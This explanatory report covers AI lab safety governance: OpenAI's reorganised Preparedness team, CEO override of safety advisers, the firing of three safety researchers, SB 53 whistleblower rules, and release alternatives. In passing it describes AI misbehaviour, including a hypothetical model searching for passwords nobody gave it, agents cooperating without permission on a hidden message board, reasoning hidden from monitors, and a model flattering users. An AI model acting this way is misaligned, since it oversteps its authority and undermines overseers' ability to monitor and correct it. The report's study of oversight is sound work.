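OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company described this as streamlining before its stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

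OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Both accounts describe specialists who each cover one kind of danger. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team, which is partly a question of terminology. Constantin argues that the important change is that no single team now has an overall view of the dangers. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one, since all the specialists report to her.

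If the specialists answer to Jain, they have kept some distance from the people who build the models, and the reorganisation may have brought them closer to the technical work. The risk is that nobody below Jain is responsible for noticing a danger that spans several specialisms. The Hugging Face breach was partly such a case, since it involved both hacking skill and agents that cooperated without permission. Outsiders do not know how many people still work on preparedness full time, whether the specialists have other duties that compete with it, or who sets their pay.

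The function survived in some form. On August 7, about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it slowed its work on the model. But the company was losing experienced people. The Financial Times reported that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had recently left.

### Should the chief executive have the last word?

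OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the chief executive or his designee can override the group. People disagree about whether this is a sensible division of labour or a serious weakness.

A lab's leaders can reasonably argue that they should be able to overrule their safety advisers. Someone has to weigh a model's risks against its benefits and take the blame for a bad decision. Advisers who would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product might block too many releases if they had a veto. OpenAI has raised a similar concern, that its Safety Advisory Group could "filibuster" a decision. A veto could even weaken the group, because a chief executive who cannot overrule advisers has more reason to appoint agreeable ones.

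The argument against having safety reviewers advise the chief executive is that he is under more pressure to launch than almost anyone else in the company. He answers to investors and watches what competitors release. Advisers who know he can ignore them and then decline to renew their terms may start telling him what he wants to hear.

OpenAI could let its chief executive keep the power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group but make that power harder to use quietly. It could require him to give the board's Safety and Security Committee written reasons before a launch the group opposed, and it could publish the number of overrides each year. The committee can already demand reports and halt a release, but it can act in time only if it knows that the group objected. This would probably help the group more than a veto would while the leadership still chooses its members.

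Executives can also dismiss a warning before it becomes formal advice. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures, according to a New York Times report that DT Next ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

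These employees could easily reach powerful people but lacked influence with them. Their emails are also relevant to California's lawsuit over the breach. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the agents' message board, but some executives had received a more general warning that monitoring was poor.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases.

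The dispute began on September 1, when The Information, a technology news site, reported from a leak that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and the company set out to find the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal reconstruction. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help it read the logs of the breach. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

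Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies it, and calls the firing "pretextual" in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

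Balesni had been promoting a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, which Financial Express quotes, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says her phone mixed the executive's inbox with her own, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

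In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory body, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were The Information's source. They say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outside investigators during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. They ask the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outsiders.

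In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. The leaders said the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, that the company had never fired anyone for doing so, and that it would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They gave no details because, they said, OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

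OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In Wang's case, she said the company had no problem with the email access itself, but she did not say what the problem was.

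OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, because a rival could copy the design of a model. Other labs guard their designs too. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Disappearing messages also make it hard for a company to check what its staff have told outsiders, although Korbak calls them basic good practice in Silicon Valley.

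But in this case, the possible trade secret was also a safety problem. If a new design hides a model's reasoning, a safety researcher has good reason to discuss it with outside experts, even though the company has good reason to stop her. A manager acting in good faith could fire an honest employee who broke a confidentiality rule while trying to do her job. An executive tired of her criticism could also use the rule as an excuse to fire her.

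The public evidence does not show which of these happened. Nobody outside has seen the messages to Greenblatt, and some may no longer exist. Greenblatt says he never shares confidential information with reporters. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say it was still developing some of them, and the company has not published the relevant text. Outsiders also do not know whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs.

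Firing Korbak could not have suppressed METR's findings on the breach, because METR had published them five weeks earlier, in late August. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but later in the month of the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with assessors from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

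Other evidence gives more reason for suspicion. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR was getting too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. He says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Ordinary disagreements at work can look like this too, but his own management chain appears to have delivered the decision, and there is no public sign that anyone independent of management reviewed it first. The SSC would have been an obvious choice to review it, because it was overseeing the investigation that two of the three had worked on.

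Whatever OpenAI's motive, the firings may make other employees more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke cannot easily be sure they are following it. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company could reduce the uncertainty without discussing any individual by publishing its rules for staff who work with assessors.

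### Whistleblowers and California's SB 53

An employee whose concerns go unheard inside the company may decide to raise them outside it. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that people who wanted to speak up about AI had no whistleblower protections. They argued that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this.

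California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

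A reviewer can report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. This gives a safety reviewer a route to the board that her manager does not control. But a quarter is a long time when a lab can train and release a model within months. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring could have used such a channel to get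 their warning to the directors as well.

Legal protections for whistleblowers have gaps that matter for internal review. The engineer who saw Heron search for a password is a software developer, so SB 53 might not cover her. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law, but a model can behave in worrying ways without anything illegal happening. Even a member of the red team might struggle to show that a few password searches amounted to a specific danger on a catastrophic scale, because early warnings are usually weak evidence.

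SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who report to METR. If Korbak or Balesni relied on the law, their warnings to managers about monitoring would probably help them more than anything they told outsiders. A court could at least order OpenAI to produce the policies and messages that the public has not seen.

Twenty House Democrats have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). Better whistleblower protection still wouldn't help a reviewer if the lab moved her to another project before she finished her tests, because she would have nothing to report yet. To protect her, the lab would need its own rule, such as requiring the board's consent before anyone takes her off the review.

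## Should critics have to propose an alternative?

Managers often answer an objection by asking what they should do instead. A lab could turn that question into a requirement that anyone who opposes a release propose a deployable alternative, meaning a concrete option the company could ship or adopt in place of the plan under review.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leans toward requiring critics to propose an alternative, since its list of recommendations does not include simply advising against release. But nobody appears to have argued publicly for or against making this an explicit rule at an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how students and managers make business decisions, and from research on why employees keep quiet.

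### What the rule would require

Under the rule, an objection to a planned release counts only if the person who raises it also proposes a deployable alternative. The rule's effect depends on what "counts" and "alternative" mean.

If critics must propose an alternative, an objection without one might never reach the lab's leaders. Under a milder rule, the leaders would receive it but would not have to answer it or wait for more tests. That would at least leave a record that someone could find after an accident.

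Deciding what counts as an alternative is harder. Suppose the red team gets past the filter on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections. Releasing Heron only to vetted customers is plainly an alternative. So is holding it for two weeks while the red team attacks a new filter, because the delay has a purpose and an end, and the leaders can weigh it against launching now. A proposal to "delay Heron until it is safe" has no end date and includes no plan for the meantime.

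It is hard to decide whether "do not release Heron" should count as an alternative. The lab can always choose it and keep selling its current model. If it counts, the rule requires almost nothing of critics, since anyone who opposes a launch can propose it. If it doesn't, a reviewer who believes that no version of Heron is safe has no effective way to object.

For an update to an existing product, keeping the old version is often a good alternative. For example, the testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update could have proposed keeping the previous version.

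A lab that wanted the rule to change behaviour would probably make it strict. A reviewer would have to propose either something to ship or a delay with a fixed length and a stated purpose, and leaders could disregard any objection that came with neither. The lab would also have to choose who judges whether a proposal is realistic. If the manager in charge of the launch decides, she can dismiss an objection by calling the alternative too slow or too expensive.

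### Why a lab might want the rule

Leaders find it easier to compare two plans than to compare a plan with a worry. They have a fairly clear idea of the value of launching Heron on Thursday, but the harm that worries the red team is a guess. If the red team instead proposes launching to 200 vetted customers on Thursday and to everyone else three weeks later, the leaders can work out what they would give up by choosing the safer plan, and they may find that it is little.

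The rule could also make objections more specific, because a reviewer can't propose a sensible fix until she has some idea of what is wrong. If OpenAI had asked the GPT-4o testers for an alternative, they might have thought about their unease for another day and recognised that the model was flattering people. They might equally have decided that their unease was not worth mentioning. Much of the disagreement about the rule is about which reaction is more common.

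A reviewer may object too often if caution has few consequences for her. When she has to design an alternative, she sees what customers would lose and how much work it would make for the builders, and she may drop a weak objection. Builders may also be more willing to listen to a reviewer who has worked on their problem than to one who has only raised objections.

### What the rule could suppress

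Some flaws have no known fix, and these can be the ones that leaders most need to hear about. If a model deceives its users and nobody knows how to train it not to, that is a stronger reason to withhold it than a fault its developers could fix within days. Yet a strict rule that critics must propose an alternative would let them raise only the fixable fault.

People who give early warnings may also be unable to propose an alternative. The OpenAI team that noticed agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 would have struggled to propose a remedy, because deleting the board would not have stopped the agents from cooperating without permission. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, exposed an error by asking how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. It did not first have to suggest a different way to train the model. Anthropic's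 staff, who knew far more about the training, investigated the question themselves.

Proposing a fix can even weaken a sound objection. Suppose a reviewer reports that Heron searches for passwords, and she proposes removing every stored password from the company's internal systems. The builders defeat her proposal by showing that it would take six months. Under the strict rule, this also defeats her objection, even though Heron still searches for passwords.

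Red-teamers also may not be good at fixing the flaws they find. A tester who can get past Heron's refusals may know little about how the lab trained it and may lack access to the training code. If she designs a fix and the lab adopts it, she can no longer test it independently, even though she may know the flaw better than anyone.

### Who has to prove what

The rule would also shift the burden of proof from the people who build a model to the people who criticise it. A safety case leaves that burden with the developer. The two approaches lead to the same decision for most models but differ on the dangerous ones. If nobody knows how to make Heron safe, the developer can't make a safety case, and Heron stays unreleased. Under the strict rule, Heron is released because its critics have no alternative to propose.

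A defender of the rule could reply that the lab can keep the burden on developers for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and ask critics for alternatives only for lesser complaints. This compromise is reasonable if someone can sort the complaints correctly at the start. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests this is difficult, since some testers who sensed a problem described it as a change of tone.

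American product liability law contains a similar requirement. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, set it out in 1998 in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. A person who claims a product's design injured her generally has to show that the maker could have reduced the danger with a "reasonable alternative design". She need not build a prototype. The Restatement also leaves room for an exception when a product is so dangerous and has so little value that no reasonable maker would sell it in any form. Some states put more of the burden on the maker. In California, since the 1978 case *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, an injured person can show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

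The comparison gives the rule only limited support. A court hears the case after the injury, when everyone knows about the danger and the question is who should pay. The claimant's lawyers can demand the maker's documents and hire engineers to design the alternative. A reviewer works before any injury, often with only a few days before release, and if the rule keeps her quiet, the lab may not learn of the danger until someone gets hurt. A lab that adopts the requirement should at least include the exception, so that a reviewer can argue that no version of a model is fit to release.

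### Critique against counter-plans

Since the late 1960s, researchers have compared two ways of getting a group to challenge its own plans. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticizes a plan without proposing an alternative. The name comes from an official whom the Catholic Church appointed from 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also write a counter-plan based on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate before the group decides. If proposing an alternative makes criticism more useful, groups that use dialectical inquiry should make better decisions than groups that use devil's advocacy.

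In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students recommend a strategy for a business case. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, where critics propose a counter-plan, some used devil's advocacy, where critics only critique, and the rest used ordinary consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both beat consensus on both measures. Dialectical inquiry also uncovered better assumptions than devil's advocacy, which is some of the best experimental evidence for requiring critics to propose an alternative.

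*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports a longer laboratory study with fast-rising middle managers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again produced better decisions than consensus, but this time neither did better than the other. Managers who used either method rethought their own assumptions more than those in consensus groups, but accepted the group's decision less. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time and their members reacted better to the process, so a few slow, unpleasant meetings at the start are not a good reason for a lab to abandon structured criticism.

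Other experiments favoured critique alone. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) had groups work on a case problem, some in person and others by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate developed and considered more solutions than groups with a counter-plan, and chose a better one. This counts against requiring critics to propose an alternative, because groups given no ready-made alternative came up with more of their own. People given a counter-plan may choose between the two options instead of looking for a third.

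Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task with no clear answer. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to write their plans. The extra time could matter in a lab with a launch date. In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier laboratory results, Schwenk had also found firmer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry.

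Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from half a century of research and concluded that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, while the field studies used managers making decisions for their own firms. The field studies therefore seem a better guide for an AI lab, but a firm that agrees to stage a formal debate about its strategy is probably more open to criticism than most, and it might have done as well with critique alone.

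The results also depend on what is measured. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game in place of a written case, using 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four experienced managers. Groups with counter-plans invested significantly more in factories and research than the others, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of longer-term thinking. They also found that people enjoyed the debates, contrary to the earlier finding about satisfaction. But only two groups of managers used each method, and heavy investment in factories can still be a mistake.

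Chanin and Simko also doubted that anyone inside a real company would be willing to attack a plan by contradicting it completely. For example, if a lab reviewer thinks Heron's release plan is sound apart from its filter, writing a full counter-plan would make her oppose things she agrees with.

Structured criticism seems to help groups decide, but the experiments give little reason to think it helps more when it comes with a counter-plan. They are also a poor guide to how large the benefit would be at a lab. A group studying a business case has to argue about fixed facts, while a red team can attack the model again to find out who is right. Fjermestad notes that leadership is clearly part of the field studies but absent from the experiments. At a lab, leaders are usually waiting for the result with a launch date in mind. More seriously, the experimenters told critics to write counter-plans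 and gave them time to do so. No critic had to choose between inventing an alternative and keeping quiet, so the results cannot show how many objections would be lost if critics were required to propose one.

### Critics who mean it and critics who were told to

A lab can appoint critics, but people may respond differently to an appointed critic than to a sincere one. Social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

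In the earlier experiment, which Nemeth began with graduate students at Berkeley in 1998, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed an injury claim by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands that ran up to "over $525,000", and everyone started below $150,000. Each participant believed she was reading messages from the other three, but the experimenters had written them. In some groups everybody agreed with her. In others, one person argued for a high award, using the same arguments whether he believed in it or the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

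Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original view, as if the exercise had reassured them that they had dealt with the objections.

Nemeth and her colleagues published the second experiment in 2001. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same scripted dissent in each group. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. Being asked to argue the position removed this effect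 even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed it.

In this experiment, the people who heard the dissent came up with the solutions. The dissenter made them think harder, which Nemeth says she could do even if she was wrong. If builders react the same way, a reviewer who sincerely reports an unsolved flaw may lead them to a fix she could not have designed.

The strict rule could also force a reviewer to argue for a plan she doesn't support. If she believes that no version of Heron is safe, she still has to name one before anyone will listen. Colleagues who know about the rule may start to treat alternatives as a formality. No one has tested this, but it would fit Nemeth's finding that people discount arguments made on request.

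Appointed critics seem to help groups, though less than real dissenters do. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups had to solve a problem in which each member held a different essential clue. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, though they also had more personal friction. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers and found that groups whose members really disagreed were less likely than groups with a devil's advocate to look only for information that supported their first choice.

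Red teams fall somewhere between the two. Like devil's advocates, they are paid to attack the model whatever they think of it, but they bring evidence as well as arguments. Heron's builders can discount a tester's criticism because criticising is her job, but they still have to deal with a log in which Heron gives forbidden instructions. The advisers who argue about what the log means are easier to dismiss. Their case rests on judgement, so it matters more whether the leaders think they believe it.

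Outside the laboratory, sincere disagreement doesn't reliably lead to good results either. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles about managers who disagree on strategy, notes that four decades of research had produced inconsistent findings. A dissenter at a company may be competing for a colleague's job, whereas the dissenter in Nemeth's experiments was a polite stranger who followed a script and had nothing to gain.

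### Staff who stay silent without a solution

Research on silence at work bears more directly on what the strict rule might suppress. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) report four studies of people's taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, where such beliefs seemed to explain why people withheld even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used surveys to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere.

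Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship* summarises research that identified a belief that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up. Another belief is that a manager may take criticism of a project personally because he identifies with it. The two probably reinforce each other, since an employee who expects to offend her manager has more reason to bring a solution.

Many employees may already suspect that they shouldn't raise a problem unless they can propose an alternative, and hold back even though no written rule requires it. A formal rule would confirm their suspicion. It would also give a manager who doesn't want to hear about a flaw a respectable reason to turn away the person who found it.

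Detert and Edmondson studied beliefs and silence, not the effect of introducing a rule, so their work cannot show how many reports a lab would lose. Safety reviewers are employed to report faults, and some would keep doing so despite the rule. The engineer who happens to see Heron search for a password has no such duty, and she is the most likely to decide that an odd observation with no explanation or remedy isn't worth her manager's time. Abolishing the rule would not be enough to change her mind. The lab would also have to tell its staff repeatedly that it wants to hear about problems nobody can solve yet.

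### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose Heron's reviewers notice 60 flaws and know how to fix 20 of them. The lab resolves 80% of the flaws that reviewers report with a fix and 40% of those they report without one. If reviewers can report everything, the lab resolves

20 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4 = 16 + 16 = 32 flaws.

Under the strict rule, reviewers report only the 20 flaws with a fix, and the lab resolves

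20 × 0.8 = 16 flaws.

The rule might also push reviewers to find more fixes, as intended. If they find *F* fixes in total, the lab resolves 0.8 × *F* flaws, which exceeds 32 only when *F* is greater than 40. The reviewers would have to more than double the number of flaws they can fix for the rule to help.

That threshold depends heavily on how the lab treats reports that come without a fix:

| Share of reports without a fix that the lab resolves | Flaws resolved under free reporting | Fixes reviewers must find for the rule to do better |
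|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | More than 20 |
| 10% | 20 | More than 25 |
| 20% | 24 | More than 30 |
| 40% | 32 | More than 40 |
| 60% | 40 | More than 50 |
| 80% | 48 | More than 60, which is impossible |

The rule that critics must propose an alternative looks best at a lab that ignores unsolved problems. Such a lab loses little when reviewers keep quiet about these problems, and it clearly gains from a few extra fixes. But it could gain more by paying attention to unsolved problems. Resolving 40% of them instead of 10% would fix 12 more flaws without requiring anything from reviewers.

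The calculation favors the rule by assuming that the lab would act on the additional fixes as often as on the original 20. Reviewers probably knew those 20 fixes because the flaws were simple, and simple flaws are easier to resolve. If the lab resolved only 60% of the harder flaws, reviewers would need 27 more fixes instead of 21 before the rule came out ahead.

Counting flaws also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that five of the 60 are serious and that reviewers can fix one of the five. Under free reporting, the lab would resolve 2.4 serious flaws on average. Now suppose the rule works well and reviewers find 45 fixes, but the new fixes are all for minor flaws. The lab would resolve 36 flaws in total, four more than before, but only 0.8 serious ones. Managers would see the total rise and could easily conclude that safety had improved.

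The example leaves out the work of reading 60 reports under free reporting. A manager who receives 40 complaints without remedies may start to skim all the reports. If that cut the share of fixable flaws the lab resolved from 80% to 50%, free reporting would resolve 26 flaws. The rule would then need 33 fixes to beat it, assuming the manager read carefully again once there were fewer reports. A lab could address this problem by sorting reports by seriousness, without requiring anyone to withhold one.

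### Designs between silence and a full counter-plan

A lab can seek alternatives without requiring critics to propose one before they are heard. The simplest way is to let reviewers report a problem first and look for options afterwards. The engineer who sees Heron search for a password files a note that day. The advisers then ask builders and reviewers to suggest remedies before the leaders meet, and the leaders see the flaw whether or not anyone has found a remedy.

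Using the figures from the worked example, suppose this search turns up another 20 fixes. The lab then has fixes for 40 flaws and reports of 20 others, and it resolves 32 + 8 = 40. Under the strict rule, the same 40 fixes would resolve only 32. For any given number of fixes, reporting first resolves at least as many flaws, so the strict rule can do better only if the threat of being ignored makes people find many more fixes. In this example, they would need more than 50 in total. The weakness of reporting first is that the search may never happen, because everyone can feel they have done their part once the note is on file.

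A lab can instead ask a reviewer to state her conditions for supporting the release. She might agree to release Heron to everyone once the red team has attacked the new filter for two weeks without getting past it. She does not have to know how to build such a filter. The builders learn what they have to achieve, and the leaders get something they can schedule, which answers much of the complaint about vague objections. The developer still has the burden of proof because it has to meet the conditions.

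Reviewers need to write conditions carefully, because builders may train Heron to pass the named test without fixing the underlying weakness. To guard against this, a reviewer should keep some of her attacks private or ask for results in situations the builders have not seen. She also has to be free to answer that she knows of no condition that would satisfy her, since leaders learn from that answer that the problem is different in kind from a leaky filter. If she can't give that answer, the requirement is effectively the same as the strict rule.

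If a separate team repairs the flaw, reviewers don't have to judge their own designs. For example, the red team describes how it got past a filter, other engineers build a new one, and the red team attacks it. This requires more staff, and the repair engineers must be senior enough to change the product. It also works better if they do not report to the manager in charge of the launch, who may prefer the quickest repair to the best one.

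Chanin and Simko also suggest dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups each write a plan, then swap and argue for the other's. Heron's builders and reviewers could each draft a release plan, and the builders would then have to argue for the reviewers' restrictions. Having to defend a proposal may make it easier to see the sense in it. Their paper does not test the method, and it would take more senior staff time than most labs would spare for an ordinary release.

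| Design | What the reviewer must supply | What happens to a flaw with no known fix | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | The flaw and something to ship, or a fixed delay with a purpose | The leaders can disregard it | Reviewers keep serious flaws to themselves |
| Report first, seek options later | The flaw | The leaders hear about it while others look for a remedy | Nobody looks |
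| Conditions for release | The flaw and what would settle it | The reviewer says that she knows of no sufficient condition | Builders train the model to pass the test |
| Separate repair team | The flaw, in enough detail to reproduce it | The team reports that it cannot fix it | The team lacks time or authority |

A lab could combine these designs by accepting every report immediately, asking the reviewer for conditions within a few days, and assigning the repair to someone else. The advisers would then present the leaders with several options, which should always include not releasing the model. The organisation would be responsible for preparing alternatives, which makes sense because it has the engineers, the budget and the knowledge of what customers would accept.

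Demanding alternatives may still be reasonable in a few cases. When reviewers are arguing about the wording of an answer and the company can reverse an update within a day, the company can fairly ask whoever dislikes one version to write another. A lab could also expect more from its senior advisers than from its testers, because the advisers see every team's work and can ask people to estimate what an option would cost. But an adviser who has looked for an alternative and found none should be able to say so, and leaders should treat that as information about the model.

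## Alternatives to full release in practice

A lab that has doubts about a model can filter its answers, limit who uses it, sell a different product instead, or delay the release. Someone has to judge whether these options would work, because each lowers a particular risk and leaves others unchanged. A restriction that sounds cautious may do nothing about the danger reviewers found.

### The range of options

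| Option | Risk it mainly lowers | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added filters | Users extracting dangerous help | Computing power; blocked legitimate work | Someone finds a way past them |
| Removing a capability or tool | Harm that depends on that ability | Usefulness to honest users | The model manages with related skills, or users supply the missing tool |
| Access for vetted users | Misuse by strangers | Vetting staff; honest customers shut out | A stolen account or a dishonest customer |
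| Staged rollout | A hidden fault reaching everyone at once | Slower sales | The next stage starts before anyone has studied the last |
| Internal use only | Misuse by outsiders | Lost revenue | The model does harm from inside the company |
| A weaker model in its place | Harm that only the stronger model could do | Performance | The substitute has faults of its own |
| More testing | Mistaken beliefs about the model | Staff time and a later launch | Testers repeat what the model already passes |
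| Delay | Launching before safeguards are ready | Revenue and position against rivals | Nobody uses the time to fix anything |

Filters cost money on every query. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one set of classifiers, models that screen prompts and answers for help with weapons, increased computing needs by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Filters also provide no protection where staff have switched them off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters.

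A lab can restrict a model's abilities by limiting what it learns or by training it to refuse. Leaving certain virology papers out of the training data may produce a model that knows less about viruses. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses still has the knowledge, and someone who stole its weights could probably recover it. Most of what labs call restricted capabilities are refusals of this kind, so the restriction depends on the lab keeping its weights secure.

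A staged rollout can mislead reviewers if the first users are also the most trustworthy. Two hundred vetted companies might use Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, for a month without once trying to misuse it. The lab would learn a good deal about Heron's reliability but little about how it would hold up if criminals tried to misuse it.

Vetting customers also does little about a model that misbehaves without being asked. If Heron searches for passwords nobody gave it, the vetted customers' passwords are at risk. Limiting the model to internal use has the same weakness, but exposes the lab's own systems instead.

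### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before an answer

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for earlier models. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. It added classifiers that checked in real time for requests for help with such weapons, and it tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched the same day, kept the standard safeguards.

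Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already described the ASL-3 standard, so reviewers did not have to invent this alternative. Outsiders, some of them working for bounties, had also spent months attacking earlier versions of the classifiers. At launch, Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections. It argued that applying the higher standard early made releases simpler because it did not have to settle that question first.

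The company also used ASL-3 for later models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a precaution for one launch became its normal practice. But the filters covered only the harms they were built for, and classifiers trained to recognise questions about nerve agents could not stop hacking. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations.

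### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6: selected partners first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. It said the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to technology companies and other organisations responsible for important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. It presented the restriction as a company decision, so it is unclear whether reviewers or executives first proposed it.

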